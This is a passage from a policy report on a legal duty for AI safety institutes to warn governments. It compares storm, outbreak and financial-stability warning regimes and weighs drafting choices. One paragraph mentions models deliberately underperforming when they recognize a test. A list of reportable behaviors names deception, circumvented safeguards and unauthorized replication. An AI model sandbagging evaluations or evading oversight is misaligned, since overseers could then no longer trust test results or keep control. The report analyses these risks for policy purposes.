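It is reasonable to suspect that the center was involved, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Its staff could have found something alarming and told Lutnick, the commerce secretary. But Lutnick didn't need a finding from the center to use export controls. He could have acted on information from the NSA or another agency, or on the UK institute's discovery of ways around the safeguards of Anthropic models. He could also have acted for trade or foreign policy reasons that had little to do with any test.

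The June action therefore can't count as a case of the center warning a minister. It does show that the department could act on a warning, whether or not it received one. If the center's tests prompted the decision, informal practice worked at least as well in Washington as it later did in London. Otherwise, the department may have restricted two of the world's most capable models without consulting its own testers.

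The center was still producing results that summer. In July, it and the UK institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to an August letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. Joint tests are useful for warning because each institute can report the findings to its own government. British ministers could hear about a dangerous Chinese model from their own institute even if officials in Washington kept the result to themselves. This matters more now that the center has stopped publishing its reports.

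### What depends on who is in office

Burnham had unusually good reasons to listen in November. The attack on the pensions department had knocked services offline the week before, and he told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister who faced fewer attacks, or who was courting investment from AI companies, might have thanked the directors for their letter without acting on it.

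President Trump might not have welcomed such a letter. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An official at the US center who had reached the same conclusion as de Zoete and Burnikell could still have written to the White House, but would have had less reason to expect thanks and almost no reason to expect Trump to publish the letter.

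Access to the institute's views also varies within Britain. In July 2026 a committee of MPs asked to meet the institute. On September 7, the day of Narayan's statement, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request had still not been confirmed after almost two months. In November, when Burnham wanted MPs to see the institute's views, they could read them the day after the date on the letter.

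## Weather and health agencies that must warn

Japan's weather agency has to warn the public of dangerous storms, whoever is in office. Health ministries have to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) within fixed time limits. In both fields, officials must often warn before they are sure of the danger, as an AI safety institute would have to. But weather services depend on statutes less than one might expect, and governments don't always obey the rules on reporting outbreaks.

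### Storm warnings in American and Japanese law

Under the U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* (2024), the US Commerce Secretary "shall have charge of the forecasting of weather, the issue of storm warnings" and several other tasks. The secretary has delegated this work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), according to a note in the Code, and NOAA's National Weather Service does it.

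The US center also belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is legally responsible for warning Americans about tornadoes, but he has no legal duty to warn anyone about AI.

The statute imposes only a weak duty to warn, however. "Shall" obliges the secretary only to "have charge of" a service. The sentence doesn't specify what should prompt a warning, who should get it or how quickly. The Weather Service settles those details in instructions to its own staff.

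Japan's law is much more specific. Under Article 13 of the *Meteorological Service Act* (1952; Japanese Law Translation), the Japan Meteorological Agency "must give suitable forecasts and warnings" to the public about storms, tsunamis, floods and other hazards. The Act defines a warning as a forecast that a serious disaster "may occur", so forecasters don't have to be certain.

A stricter rule applies to the most serious cases. The agency must issue an emergency warning when conditions such as rainfall meet criteria it has set in advance. It must consult the governors of the affected prefectures before setting the criteria, and they must consult their mayors. The agency must then publish the criteria, so anyone can check afterward whether it should have issued a warning.

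The Act also requires the agency, after issuing a warning, to immediately notify the police, the fire agency, the prefectures and the public broadcaster, among others. The broadcaster must air the warning immediately. Prefectures and mayors must "make efforts" to pass on an ordinary warning, but for an emergency warning, prefectures must tell the mayors, and the mayors must take steps to tell the public.

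The Act also requires certain ships and aircraft to report their weather observations to the agency, so the agency doesn't depend on their goodwill for this data. The agency must tell the same bodies when most kinds of warning are no longer needed. Nobody else may issue such warnings unless the cabinet makes an exception.

Article 11-2 is even closer to what a duty to warn about AI might look like. If the agency's director-general finds a risk of a large earthquake in designated areas, they must "immediately report to the Prime Minister", and must report again whenever circumstances change. The rule is set in law and has a trigger, an obligation, a named recipient and a deadline, but it doesn't require the prime minister to respond.

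But the rule has a serious problem because scientists can't reliably predict earthquakes. In 2017 a Japanese government panel concluded that scientists could not make predictions as precise as the system assumed. The agency had never sent a prime minister such a report.

### Whether the Met Office has to warn the public

The UK's weather service, the Met Office, has issued severe weather warnings through a national service since 1988. The service began because of the damage from the Great Storm of October 1987, according to the Met Office (2026).

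The Met Office believes it has a legal duty to give these warnings. On its web page *Environmental Hazards and Resilience Services*, it writes that emergency legislation requires local responders to have regard to the Met Office's "duty to warn the public". The World Meteorological Organization's *WMO Register of Alerting Authorities* cites the same legislation as the basis for the Met Office's alerts.

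The legislation is weaker than that. Regulation 35 of *The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* (2005) requires local responders, such as councils and emergency services, to have regard to "the arrangements maintained by" the Met Office and others to warn the public. It places the duty on the responders and treats other bodies' warning arrangements as already in place. In its framework document, the Met Office (2025) describes its duty under the Act as cooperating and sharing information with other responders.

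The document does list one firm duty. An international convention on safety at sea requires the Met Office to issue warnings for shipping, so those warnings have a clearer legal basis than its warnings to people on land.

Warnings on land rest mainly on an agreement between the science secretary and the Met Office. The *Customer Supplier Agreement* (2024) requires the Met Office to provide severe weather warnings that are "trustworthy and useful" and meet performance measures. A customer group with an independent chair sets the requirements and monitors the results. A court probably couldn't enforce the agreement, because the Met Office is legally part of the department that signed it. That department no longer exists, and the *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet on its abolition doesn't mention the Met Office.

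Britain's storm warnings are decent evidence against the need for a law requiring AI warnings. If an agreement between officials can produce reliable storm warnings, a similar agreement might produce reliable AI warnings.

But storms are an easier case. The Met Office warns often and in public, and if it misses a storm, the miss is obvious by the next morning. Its forecasters also have little reason to keep quiet. An AI safety institute would warn rarely and mostly in private, and its staff might worry about losing access to a company's models. If a director withheld an alarming result, outsiders might not find out for years. An agreement could still help if it included an independent group that saw the institute's results and could ask why it hadn't reported them.

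### How often tornado warnings are right

Tornado forecasters often have only minutes to decide, under uncertainty, whether to issue a warning. The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by the agency's director (Graham, 2026).

The Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned a research institute to review these warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) compares the service's record with its own targets.

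| Measure | How the service calculates it | Target | Record over the 12 years from fiscal 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes caught | The share of each tornado's path, minute by minute, that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| False alarms | The share of warnings that no tornado followed | At most 71% | Met in 9 years |
| Lead time | The average notice for each minute of a tornado, counting zero where there was no warning | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |

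The false alarm target is loose. The service would have met it in 2025 even if no tornado had followed about 2,140 of its 3,014 warnings.

Tornado warnings have had an average lead time of about eight minutes since 2017, judging by the gap that Bewley and colleagues report between two ways of measuring it. The service publishes the more favorable figure. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. People further along the tornado's path had up to nine minutes' notice, so the official lead time was 2.65 minutes, although most people would say the warning had none. Since 2008 NOAA has published results calculated this way alongside results based on the older, simpler definition, which overstated how well the service was doing.

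The record looks better for the worst storms. Since 2008, the service has met its 13-minute target for tornadoes in the top three of six strength categories. These cause by far the most damage per storm, but they make up only about 44 of the 1,400 tornadoes a year.

Forecasters can't easily reduce false alarms and missed tornadoes at the same time. In 2005, when NOAA failed to meet its false alarm target, it reported that catching more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media found these "tolerable" in exchange for more notice.

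Forecasters seem to have become less willing to issue warnings after the spring of 2011, when a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. A review found that many residents had been slow to react to the sirens because they heard them so often. False alarms then fell slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning and people had less time to take shelter. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish why performance changed, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before warning.

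An AI institute would face the same choice. A director whom ministers mocked for one false alarm would probably wait for stronger evidence the next time, and might then miss a real jump. The Weather Service avoids some of this pressure because its targets openly allow for many false alarms. A duty to warn about AI should also allow for them, though a false alarm about AI could do much more harm than sending people to a basement for half an hour.

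The Weather Service also has no power over how people prepare. In its reply to the review, NOAA pointed out that requiring storm shelters in every home is outside the service's mission. Most AI safety institutes have just as little power over AI companies.

### How countries must report outbreaks

WHO's members adopted the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, and the rules bind nearly every country. Earlier rules required countries to report only a few named diseases, and SARS, being new, wasn't one of them.

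Under the current rules, national officials must assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They use a decision instrument in Annex 2, which asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, without going through the questions. Each country must also have an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

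Suppose several patients in one city develop a severe pneumonia that doctors can't identify. Officials must notify WHO even if they don't know whether it spreads between people, because the illness is serious and unexpected, which meets two of the criteria for notification. They can send the missing details later.

WHO can ask a country to verify reports of an outbreak from doctors, journalists or other governments, without waiting for the country to report it. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours. This is a valuable safeguard, because a government that tries to hide an outbreak by ignoring WHO's request breaks this rule as well as the duty to report.

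WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing from a committee of experts. The declaration comes with recommendations, which countries may ignore. Since September 2025 the rules have also included a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The rules set no fines for countries that report late.

### The EU's alert system for health threats

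Under a 2022 regulation on serious cross-border threats to health, EU countries must also post an alert in the Early Warning and Response System, a secure network that connects national health authorities and the European Commission.

The duty to alert the EU system applies when a threat is unusual, deadly, fast-growing or too large for one country to handle, and when it also affects or may affect more than one member state and needs or may need a joint response. A country that notifies WHO of an outbreak must alert the EU system at the same time or earlier. Under an earlier version of the law, the Commission required alerts within 24 hours of a government or the Commission first learning of a threat.

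The regulation places the same duty on the Commission, but the Commission has no general duty to warn governments about a dangerous AI model. It would have to post an alert if its staff learned that a new virus was spreading in two countries. It probably wouldn't have to if its AI Office learned that a model could help someone design such a virus, because a model's abilities don't clearly fit any of the categories the regulation covers, which are biological, chemical and environmental threats and threats of unknown origin.

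### Covid-19 and the cost of reporting

China's handling of the first Covid-19 cases shows that a country can nearly meet the deadlines and still fail to warn others properly. On December 27, 2019, a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported several unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials. On December 30, the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent internal notices, which leaked online. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a notice on the commission's website and from online reports. It asked China for information on January 1, and Chinese officials replied on January 3 with details of 44 cases.

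If national officials first heard of the outbreak on December 31, the two time limits together would have run out on January 3. In that case, China was roughly on time, although its reply to WHO was late. Withholding information was the worse failure. The Associated Press later found that government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by about January 2, but China didn't share it with WHO until around January 12. Chinese officials first publicly confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. By then, police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

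WHO was also slow. Its expert committee split over whether to recommend an emergency declaration on January 22 and 23, and the director-general declared one on January 30. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have acted a week earlier.

China's local officials had political reasons to play down bad news, but an honest government can also have good reasons to hesitate. On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported the variant later called Omicron to WHO. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries, and many other governments soon imposed similar bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for finding the variant quickly. The variant was already spreading elsewhere by then, so South Africa suffered for a warning that mostly benefited other countries.

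The health rules are meant to limit such harm. A country that significantly restricts international travel beyond WHO's advice must give WHO its scientific reasons, normally within 48 hours. In early 2020 many countries didn't. The requirement is still sensible, because it requires governments to explain an overreaction as well as a failure to act.

AI companies have much the same fear. After Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026, other companies might have concluded that it's safer to show officials less.

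### Which features would work for AI

The four health questions could apply fairly well to AI. Claude Mythos Preview would have counted as unexpected because it exceeded both of the UK institute's trends in hacking ability. Anthropic's judgment that it was too dangerous to release suggests the impact was serious. Two of the answers would therefore have been yes, without anyone having to agree on what test score marks a capability jump.

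A government could also publish its warning criteria in advance, as Japan does, although it might need to keep some thresholds secret. A contact who answers at any hour would be cheap and useful. So would a right to demand that companies respond quickly to outside rumors, since employees and researchers may notice a jump in capabilities before a company reports it.

Japan's ban on unofficial warnings would be a bad rule to copy for AI. It makes sense for storms because the agency has the best data and conflicting warnings could send people the wrong way. With AI, the companies have the best data, and some of the clearest warnings have come from their own employees.

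The long record of past events is the hardest part of weather agencies' warning systems for AI safety institutes to copy. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks lead times, missed tornadoes and false alarms from 1986 to 2016. The UK institute has existed for three years and has seen only a few events that might count as jumps.

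If an AI safety institute's actual false alarm rate were 70 percent, it would need about 81 separate warnings to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. At two warnings a year, that would take about 40 years. The Weather Service issues that many tornado warnings every ten days on average.

There is also no agreed way to check afterward whether an AI warning was right. After a tornado, surveyors inspect the damage and rate the storm on a standard scale. No such scale exists for jumps in AI capability, and the UK institute's own figures for how long AI hacking ability takes to double have ranged from four to eight months.

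A tornado warning doesn't affect the tornado, but a warning about an AI model might lead the company to fix or withhold it. If that prevented harm, the warning might look like a false alarm even though it had worked. Warnings about outbreaks have the same problem when doctors contain the disease early. An institute should therefore judge its warnings by whether the model had the reported ability, rather than by whether anyone got hurt.

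Institutes could start such a record now by writing down dated forecasts and checking them later. The UK institute already has one wrong forecast to include, since it expected its hardest hacking test to last much longer than it did.

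## Financial-stability bodies that must warn ministers

Financial crises are rare, and nobody can reliably measure how close one is, so central banks and other financial authorities face much the same problem as an AI safety institute. Some of them must warn governments directly. In the UK, the Bank of England must tell the Treasury immediately if it sees a material risk that a failing bank will need public money.

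### Section 58 and the Bank of England

When the bank Northern Rock ran into trouble in 2007, the Treasury, the Bank of England and a separate regulator shared responsibility for financial stability, and it wasn't clear who was in charge. Parliament later gave the Bank of England the leading role and a duty to warn.

The duty is in section 58 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012). The Bank "must immediately notify the Treasury" if it appears to the Bank that there is a material risk of any of three situations:

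- The Treasury might reasonably be expected to consider giving a financial institution financial help.
- The authorities might reasonably be expected to use their powers over failing banks, at some cost to the Treasury.
- The scheme that compensates customers of failed firms might reasonably be expected to ask for public money.

The Bank must give or confirm the notice in writing, but the notice needs only "a general indication" of the problem. The governor can therefore phone first and finish the analysis later.

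If a mid-sized bank lost a tenth of its deposits in one day, a material risk that the Treasury might reasonably want to help would be enough to require the Bank of England to warn the Treasury. The Bank of England wouldn't first have to conclude that the mid-sized bank was going to fail, or that the Treasury would rescue it.

This trigger also doesn't require agreement on how unstable the financial system is. The Bank only has to judge whether ministers may soon face a decision about public money. An AI institute could similarly judge whether ministers may soon need to act.

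### How the Bank and the Treasury apply it

The Bank of England's memorandum with the Treasury (Bank of England, 2025) sets out how section 58 works in practice. The Bank must report a risk to public money however small the amount at stake. After giving notice, it must explain how the risk could develop and what could be done about it, and tell the Treasury when the risk has passed.

The memorandum sets a weaker deadline for notice than the Act, "as soon as reasonably practicable" rather than "immediately", although a memorandum can't override an Act. It is also vague about which risks require notice. Section 65 of the 2012 Act requires the memorandum to cover what the Treasury and the Bank regard as a "material risk", but the 2025 version mentions only a range of factors relating to the "nature and probability" of the risk. Without a clearer definition, it would be hard to prove that the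 Bank had given notice too late.

The most useful part may be the arrangement for earlier, less formal warnings. Officials from both sides meet regularly, and the Bank must make sure the Treasury knows about every institution it supervises that faces heightened risks, even if public money is not yet at material risk. By the time a formal notice arrives, Treasury officials should already know which institution it concerns. If the Treasury spots a problem first, it can ask the Bank to assess whether a notice is needed.

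A notice from the Bank can also allow the Treasury to direct the Bank to take steps such as lending to an institution that the Bank considers insolvent. The Treasury must first consult the Bank and be satisfied that there is a serious threat to financial stability. It can also use this power without a notice if it has already provided financial help. When the UK institute writes to British ministers, they gain no such power over AI companies.

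It is also in the Bank's interest to comply. It needs the Treasury's permission to make emergency loans outside its normal lending schemes, so a governor who kept quiet about a failing bank might soon have to ask for permission anyway. The director of an AI institute needs nothing from ministers when a test produces an alarming result, so a duty to warn about AI would depend more on someone checking that the director had complied.

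### The Financial Policy Committee's regular reports

Section 58 is for emergencies, while the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers that build up more slowly, such as excessive borrowing. By law the committee must publish a Financial Stability Report twice a year, giving its view of the risks and the outlook. The governor and the chancellor, who heads the Treasury, must then meet to discuss it, and the Treasury must publish a record of the meeting.

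The committee can also make recommendations. The two main financial regulators have to comply with some of these or explain why they won't, but the Treasury has no such duty.

The required meeting is a clever feature and would be very easy to copy. A chancellor can ignore a report, but it's harder to claim ignorance after a meeting about it. But the committee can mention a danger in a regular report years in advance without anyone fixing it. In 2018 it discussed the risks from pension funds that invested with borrowed money. In September 2022 a sudden fall in the price of British government bonds forced many of these funds to sell, and the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the cycle of falling prices and forced sales.

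### The American council that reports to Congress

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has a weaker duty to warn. Congress created it in 2010, with the treasury secretary as chair and the heads of the main financial regulators among its ten voting members. Every year it must report to Congress on emerging threats to financial stability, and the secretary must testify about the report. Its 2023 report was the first to list AI as a vulnerability in the financial system.

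The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has no duty to alert Congress between its annual reports. It published one in December 2022, less than three months before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the next nine months after the collapse. The council also can't do much to warn the treasury secretary, because the secretary chairs it.

But the law has two features that an AI law could borrow. Each voting member must sign a statement on whether the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, and a member who thinks they aren't must say what else they should do. Members have tended to sign the same short text, but a worried member could use the statement to disagree in public. The council can also formally recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which has 90 days to adopt them, adopt similar ones or explain in writing why it won't.

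### Who decides on a European warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Under Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, it "shall provide warnings" when significant risks to financial stability "are identified". It can address them to the EU, member states or various supervisors, and must send copies to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission at the same time.

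Its General Board can issue a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to issue a recommendation or make a warning public. The board has 37 voting members, and at least 25 must normally attend. At a meeting of 25, it would take 13 votes to issue a warning and 17 to make it public.

The duty is somewhat circular, because the members who vote on a warning also decide whether a risk is significant enough to require one. If 13 of 25 think it isn't, no duty arises. Even so, the other 12 can argue for a warning more strongly under "shall" than they could under the "may" that governs the EU's expert panel on AI.

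Under Article 18, the board decides case by case whether to publish a warning. It must first tell the Council, early enough for the Council to react. The recipients may publish a reply.

The "act or explain" rule in Article 17 applies only to recommendations, so a government that receives only a warning doesn't have to answer. A recommendation must include a timeline, and its recipient must report what it has done and justify any inaction. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it tells the European Parliament and the Council.

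The ESRB must also send the Council a confidential warning, with an assessment of the situation, when it determines that an emergency may arise. That warning would reach the governments of all 27 member states at once, which no warning about AI is guaranteed to do.

### Whether governments acted on the warnings

The ESRB has published five sets of warnings.

| Adopted | Published | Subject | Recipients |
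|---|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2016 | November 28, 2016 | Housing | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK |
| June 27, 2019 | September 23, 2019 | Housing | The Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway |
| December 2, 2021 | February 11, 2022 | Housing | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia |
| September 22, 2022 | September 29, 2022 | The whole financial system | The EU and its financial supervisors |
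| June 25, 2026 | July 7, 2026 | Cyberattacks using frontier AI | Financial authorities and firms in the EU |

The housing warnings concerned problems such as overpriced homes and households with too much debt. The ESRB (2022) sent the third set to the responsible ministers, as it had done in 2016. All 18 countries tightened their rules after being warned, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024). The new measures were enough in eight countries. Eight of the ten countries whose measures fell short later received recommendations.

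This is a decent record, but it doesn't prove that the warnings worked. House prices were rising quickly in many of these countries, and some governments would presumably have acted anyway.

Recommendations produced more measurable results. By late 2024, the ESRB had assessed how recipients responded to 24 of them. Recipients complied fully or largely in 77 percent of cases and partly in 3 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, they did nothing but gave an explanation that the assessors accepted.

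Those grades can overstate how far governments complied, however, as Germany's case shows. In 2021 the board recommended that Germany limit the size of mortgages relative to the value of the home. German officials urged lenders to be careful instead. They pointed to data from a single credit broker, which showed that the average new loan had fallen from 83 percent of the home's value in 2019 to 73 percent in late 2022. The assessors accepted this, although they doubted that official statements would have the same effect as a limit. On their scale, well-explained inaction scores the same as full compliance. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024) graded Germany "fully compliant" overall.

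Five months before that grade, the ESRB's *Follow-up report on vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors* (2024) had judged Germany's housing policies only partly sufficient. It judged Luxembourg's and Sweden's the same way, although the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) had graded both countries "fully compliant". Act or explain is good at getting governments to respond, but much of the danger can remain even when the response is satisfactory.

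The general warning of September 2022 is harder to judge. In it, the ESRB told supervisors and financial firms to prepare for severe shocks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The ESRB adopted the warning the day before a British budget set off the bond crisis, and published it the day after the Bank of England stepped in. Some of the risks it described never occurred in the EU. The ESRB concedes that the warning's effect is hard to measure, but argues that it helped officials push through reforms.

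### A formal warning about frontier AI

The newest warning is about AI. On June 25, 2026, the board concluded that cyber risk ["has become severe"](ESRB).

The warning concerns AI models that can find flaws in critical software and ways to exploit them, according to *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026), a statement from Sveriges Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The board urged financial firms to strengthen their defenses and encouraged authorities to take the risk into account in their supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

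The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body, already has a duty to warn governments about AI dangers that threaten the financial system. It doesn't test frontier models, and it issued its warning only after Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger widely known. A model that was excellent at AI research but posed no obvious threat to banks would probably fall outside the board's mission. Because the board issued a warning rather than a recommendation, nobody has to explain why they didn't act on it.

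### Six questions for four financial bodies

| Question | Bank of England, section 58 | Financial Policy Committee | ESRB | US council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | A material risk that public money may be needed | Two reports a year | A significant risk to financial stability | A yearly report |
| "Must" or "may"? | "Must" | "Must" | "Shall" for warnings | "Shall" |
| Is there a named recipient? | The Treasury | The public, then the chancellor | Chosen case by case, with copies to the EU institutions | Congress |
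| Is there a deadline? | Immediately | Twice a year | No | Yearly |
| Must the recipient respond? | No | The chancellor must meet the governor | Only to recommendations | Not to the report; regulators must answer formal recommendations |
| What is the legal footing? | An Act of Parliament | An Act of Parliament | An EU regulation | An Act of Congress |

Of the four bodies, the one covered by Section 58 has the clearest duty to warn. The ESRB also has a duty to warn, but no deadline for doing so. The other two only have to report regularly.

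### Why critics call such bodies slow

The main criticism of the ESRB is that it consists largely of the authorities it is supposed to warn. National central banks or other national authorities hold 27 of its 37 votes, and many of them help set the housing rules that the board assesses. A governor who votes to criticize another country's policy may see their own country's policy criticized the next year.

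The dates support the critics. The ESRB started work in January 2011 but didn't issue its first warnings until September 2016. Austria received one of those warnings but no recommendation until December 2021.

The ESRB replies that majority voting stops any one member from blocking a warning, and that its permanent staff offer an impartial view. Members must not take instructions from governments, and none may hold a post in a central government. The ESRB also argues that the threat of a warning makes authorities act early, and that officials who face political resistance at home sometimes welcome outside pressure. These arguments are plausible, but early action prompted by the threat of a warning is almost impossible to measure. The four people who led the 2024 review had all held senior posts in the ESRB or the European Central Bank, so they were not the most skeptical reviewers available.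 The European Commission also drew on its own experience as a board member when it reviewed the ESRB.

An AI safety institute has less of this problem, since it doesn't set the policies that its warnings might discredit. The problem would return if governments gave the job of warning to a committee of departments, some of which wanted to attract AI companies.

### Why private warnings are hard to check

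Neither section 58 nor the memorandum requires anyone to publish a notice. If the Bank of England gave no notice and the failing bank recovered, the public would probably never find out. Even in a well-known case, it can be unclear whether the Bank gave notice. The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009*, on the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023, mentions "potential public funds implications", but there seems to be no published notice.

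The best argument against warning the public is that publicity can cause the disaster. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency help, and customers were queuing outside its branches the next morning. But secrecy has drawbacks too. In the autumn of 2008 the Bank of England lent two large banks as much as £61.6 billion, and the public didn't learn of it until November 2009.

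For the most serious cases, the memorandum now requires the Treasury to tell Parliament immediately if it directs the Bank to act. If the operation has to stay secret, the chancellor must instead tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence, and Parliament gets the documents once secrecy is no longer needed. The ESRB's chair similarly holds private talks at least twice a year with senior members of a European Parliament committee. A similar arrangement for AI could let a few legislators hear about a dangerous model without helping attackers, and they could later ask why an institute had or hadn't warned its minister.

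### Where finance and AI differ

Financial authorities have access to much more information than AI institutes do. The Bank of England supervises banks and can require them to hand over information, while the UK institute relies on companies to share it voluntarily.

AI also changes faster than housing markets. Thirty-three months passed between the ESRB's first housing warnings and its first recommendations to the same countries. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete doubled every five months, it would grow roughly a hundredfold in that time. The ESRB took 12 days to publish its AI warning after adopting it, longer than the week the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release.

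## How a duty to warn about AI could be drafted

Anyone who drafts a duty to warn about AI has to decide what triggers it, who receives the warning and how soon, whether the warning stays secret, what the recipient must do next, and how to protect the official who sends it. The UK is a convenient example because two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws in the autumn of 2026, while the government was amending a cybersecurity bill. Drafters in Japan or Canada would face most of the same choices.

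### What should trigger a warning

The simplest trigger is a test score. Parliament could require a warning when a model completes, say, hacking tasks that would take an expert 20 hours. It would be clear afterward whether the duty had applied, and a director would need little courage to send a warning that the law required. But drafters must set the threshold before they know which ability will matter. A threshold for hacking wouldn't have covered the faster AI research that the UK institute's directors described to Prime Minister Burnham in November.

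People can also game a threshold. A developer who knows the number can train a model to score just below it, and a nervous director can delay the test. The model itself may also be a problem, since it could underperform on purpose if it recognizes a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra usually recognized the institute's tests. Keeping the tasks secret helps against developers but does little about delays or models that recognize tests.

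The alternative is to rely on expert judgment and require a director to warn when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a danger. This covers abilities that nobody thought to test for. But two honest directors could disagree about whether the same evidence meets this standard, and a director who depends on companies' goodwill could find reasons to doubt a worrying result.

A drafter can use both a test threshold and staff judgment, but it matters a lot whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose each method catches 70 percent of real capability jumps, independently of the other. The institute would catch 91 percent of jumps if either method were enough to trigger a warning, but 49 percent if the law required both. Requiring both would also reduce false alarms. If each method wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, "or" produces false alarms for 19 percent of harmless models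 and "and" for 1 percent. The real differences would be smaller, because the staff would be reading the same test results. Still, "or" is the better word if a missed jump would do much more harm than a false alarm.

The numerical thresholds probably belong in a code of practice rather than in the Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants AI law in general to state broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update faster. Someone could quietly raise a threshold that a new model is about to cross, so any change to the code should go to Parliament.

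Examples would help a director exercise judgment, as they do in the American CRITIC directive. One existing list comes from MPs, who in September suggested asking AI companies whether they would accept mandatory reports of deceptive behavior, circumvented safeguards, unauthorized replication and signs that human control may be failing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). The list mostly covers things a model has already done, so a drafter would have to add the case of a model that has behaved perfectly but has suddenly become excellent at AI research.

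### How likely the danger has to be

A director also needs to know how sure to be before issuing a warning. Suppose acting on a warning costs £50 million, mostly for emergency security work and a delayed product launch, and averts a £2 billion loss if the danger is real. Acting is then worth the cost if the probability that the danger is real is above £50 million ÷ £2 billion, or 2.5 percent.

Warnings issued at exactly that probability would be wrong 39 times in 40, so a director who issued two a year could expect to be right about once every 20 years. Over 40 warnings, the government would spend £2 billion (40 × £50 million) to avert one loss of £2 billion, and would break even. In practice it would do worse, because ministers would stop listening long before the fortieth warning.

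The amounts are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If acting averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 5 percent. If the loss is instead £200 billion, the threshold falls to 0.025 percent, which no tester could tell apart from zero.

Graded warning levels could avoid much of the cost of false alarms. A lower level, called a watch, could commit the government only to £1 million of further tests. If those tests were always right, 40 watches would cost £40 million and responding to the one real danger would cost another £50 million, for a total of £90 million instead of £2 billion. If the tests wrongly confirmed three of the 39 false alarms, the total would be £240 million, still far less than £2 billion.

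The higher level, a warning, could start at a probability of 30 percent. Warnings issued at exactly 30 percent would be wrong seven times in ten, which is just within the false alarm target for American tornado warnings.

Ministers may learn to ignore every grade below the top one. But with the costs above, a 10 percent chance of danger would justify spending the £50 million at once if there were no time for more tests. So a notice should give the director's probability as well as the grade.

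### Who sends the notice and who receives it

The UK institute has two directors, so a clause that places the duty on "the Director" would let each of them leave an awkward notice for the other to issue. The duty should fall on both, and either should be able to fulfill it.

Naming a recipient is difficult because governments keep changing. A clause from June 2026 that named the science secretary would have needed rewriting in July, when Burnham abolished the secretary's department. The drafter could instead name the prime minister, whose post is unlikely to be abolished. But a prime minister's staff filter the mail, and a notice about a 5 percent risk might get only an acknowledgment.

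A sensible compromise is to require the institute to notify the minister responsible for it and send a copy to the prime minister. The minister would have to reply, and the copy would make it hard for anyone to suppress the news.

The clause should also stop anyone from delaying or editing the notice before it reaches the minister. Henry de Zoete, one of the directors, gave evidence to MPs in October on the same panel as Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026)). Senior officials normally expect to see what their department sends to ministers, which is reasonable for most papers, but they should receive this notice at the same time as the minister.

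### Regular reports and urgent notices

Governments like regular reports because they are predictable and nobody has to decide that something is alarming. But a yearly report is too slow for AI. If a measured ability doubles every five months, as the UK institute found for hacking, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, between yearly reports and 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, between quarterly ones. If a model could manage one-hour tasks at the time of one report, its successor would manage tasks of more than five hours by the next yearly report, or about 90 minutes by the next quarterly one.

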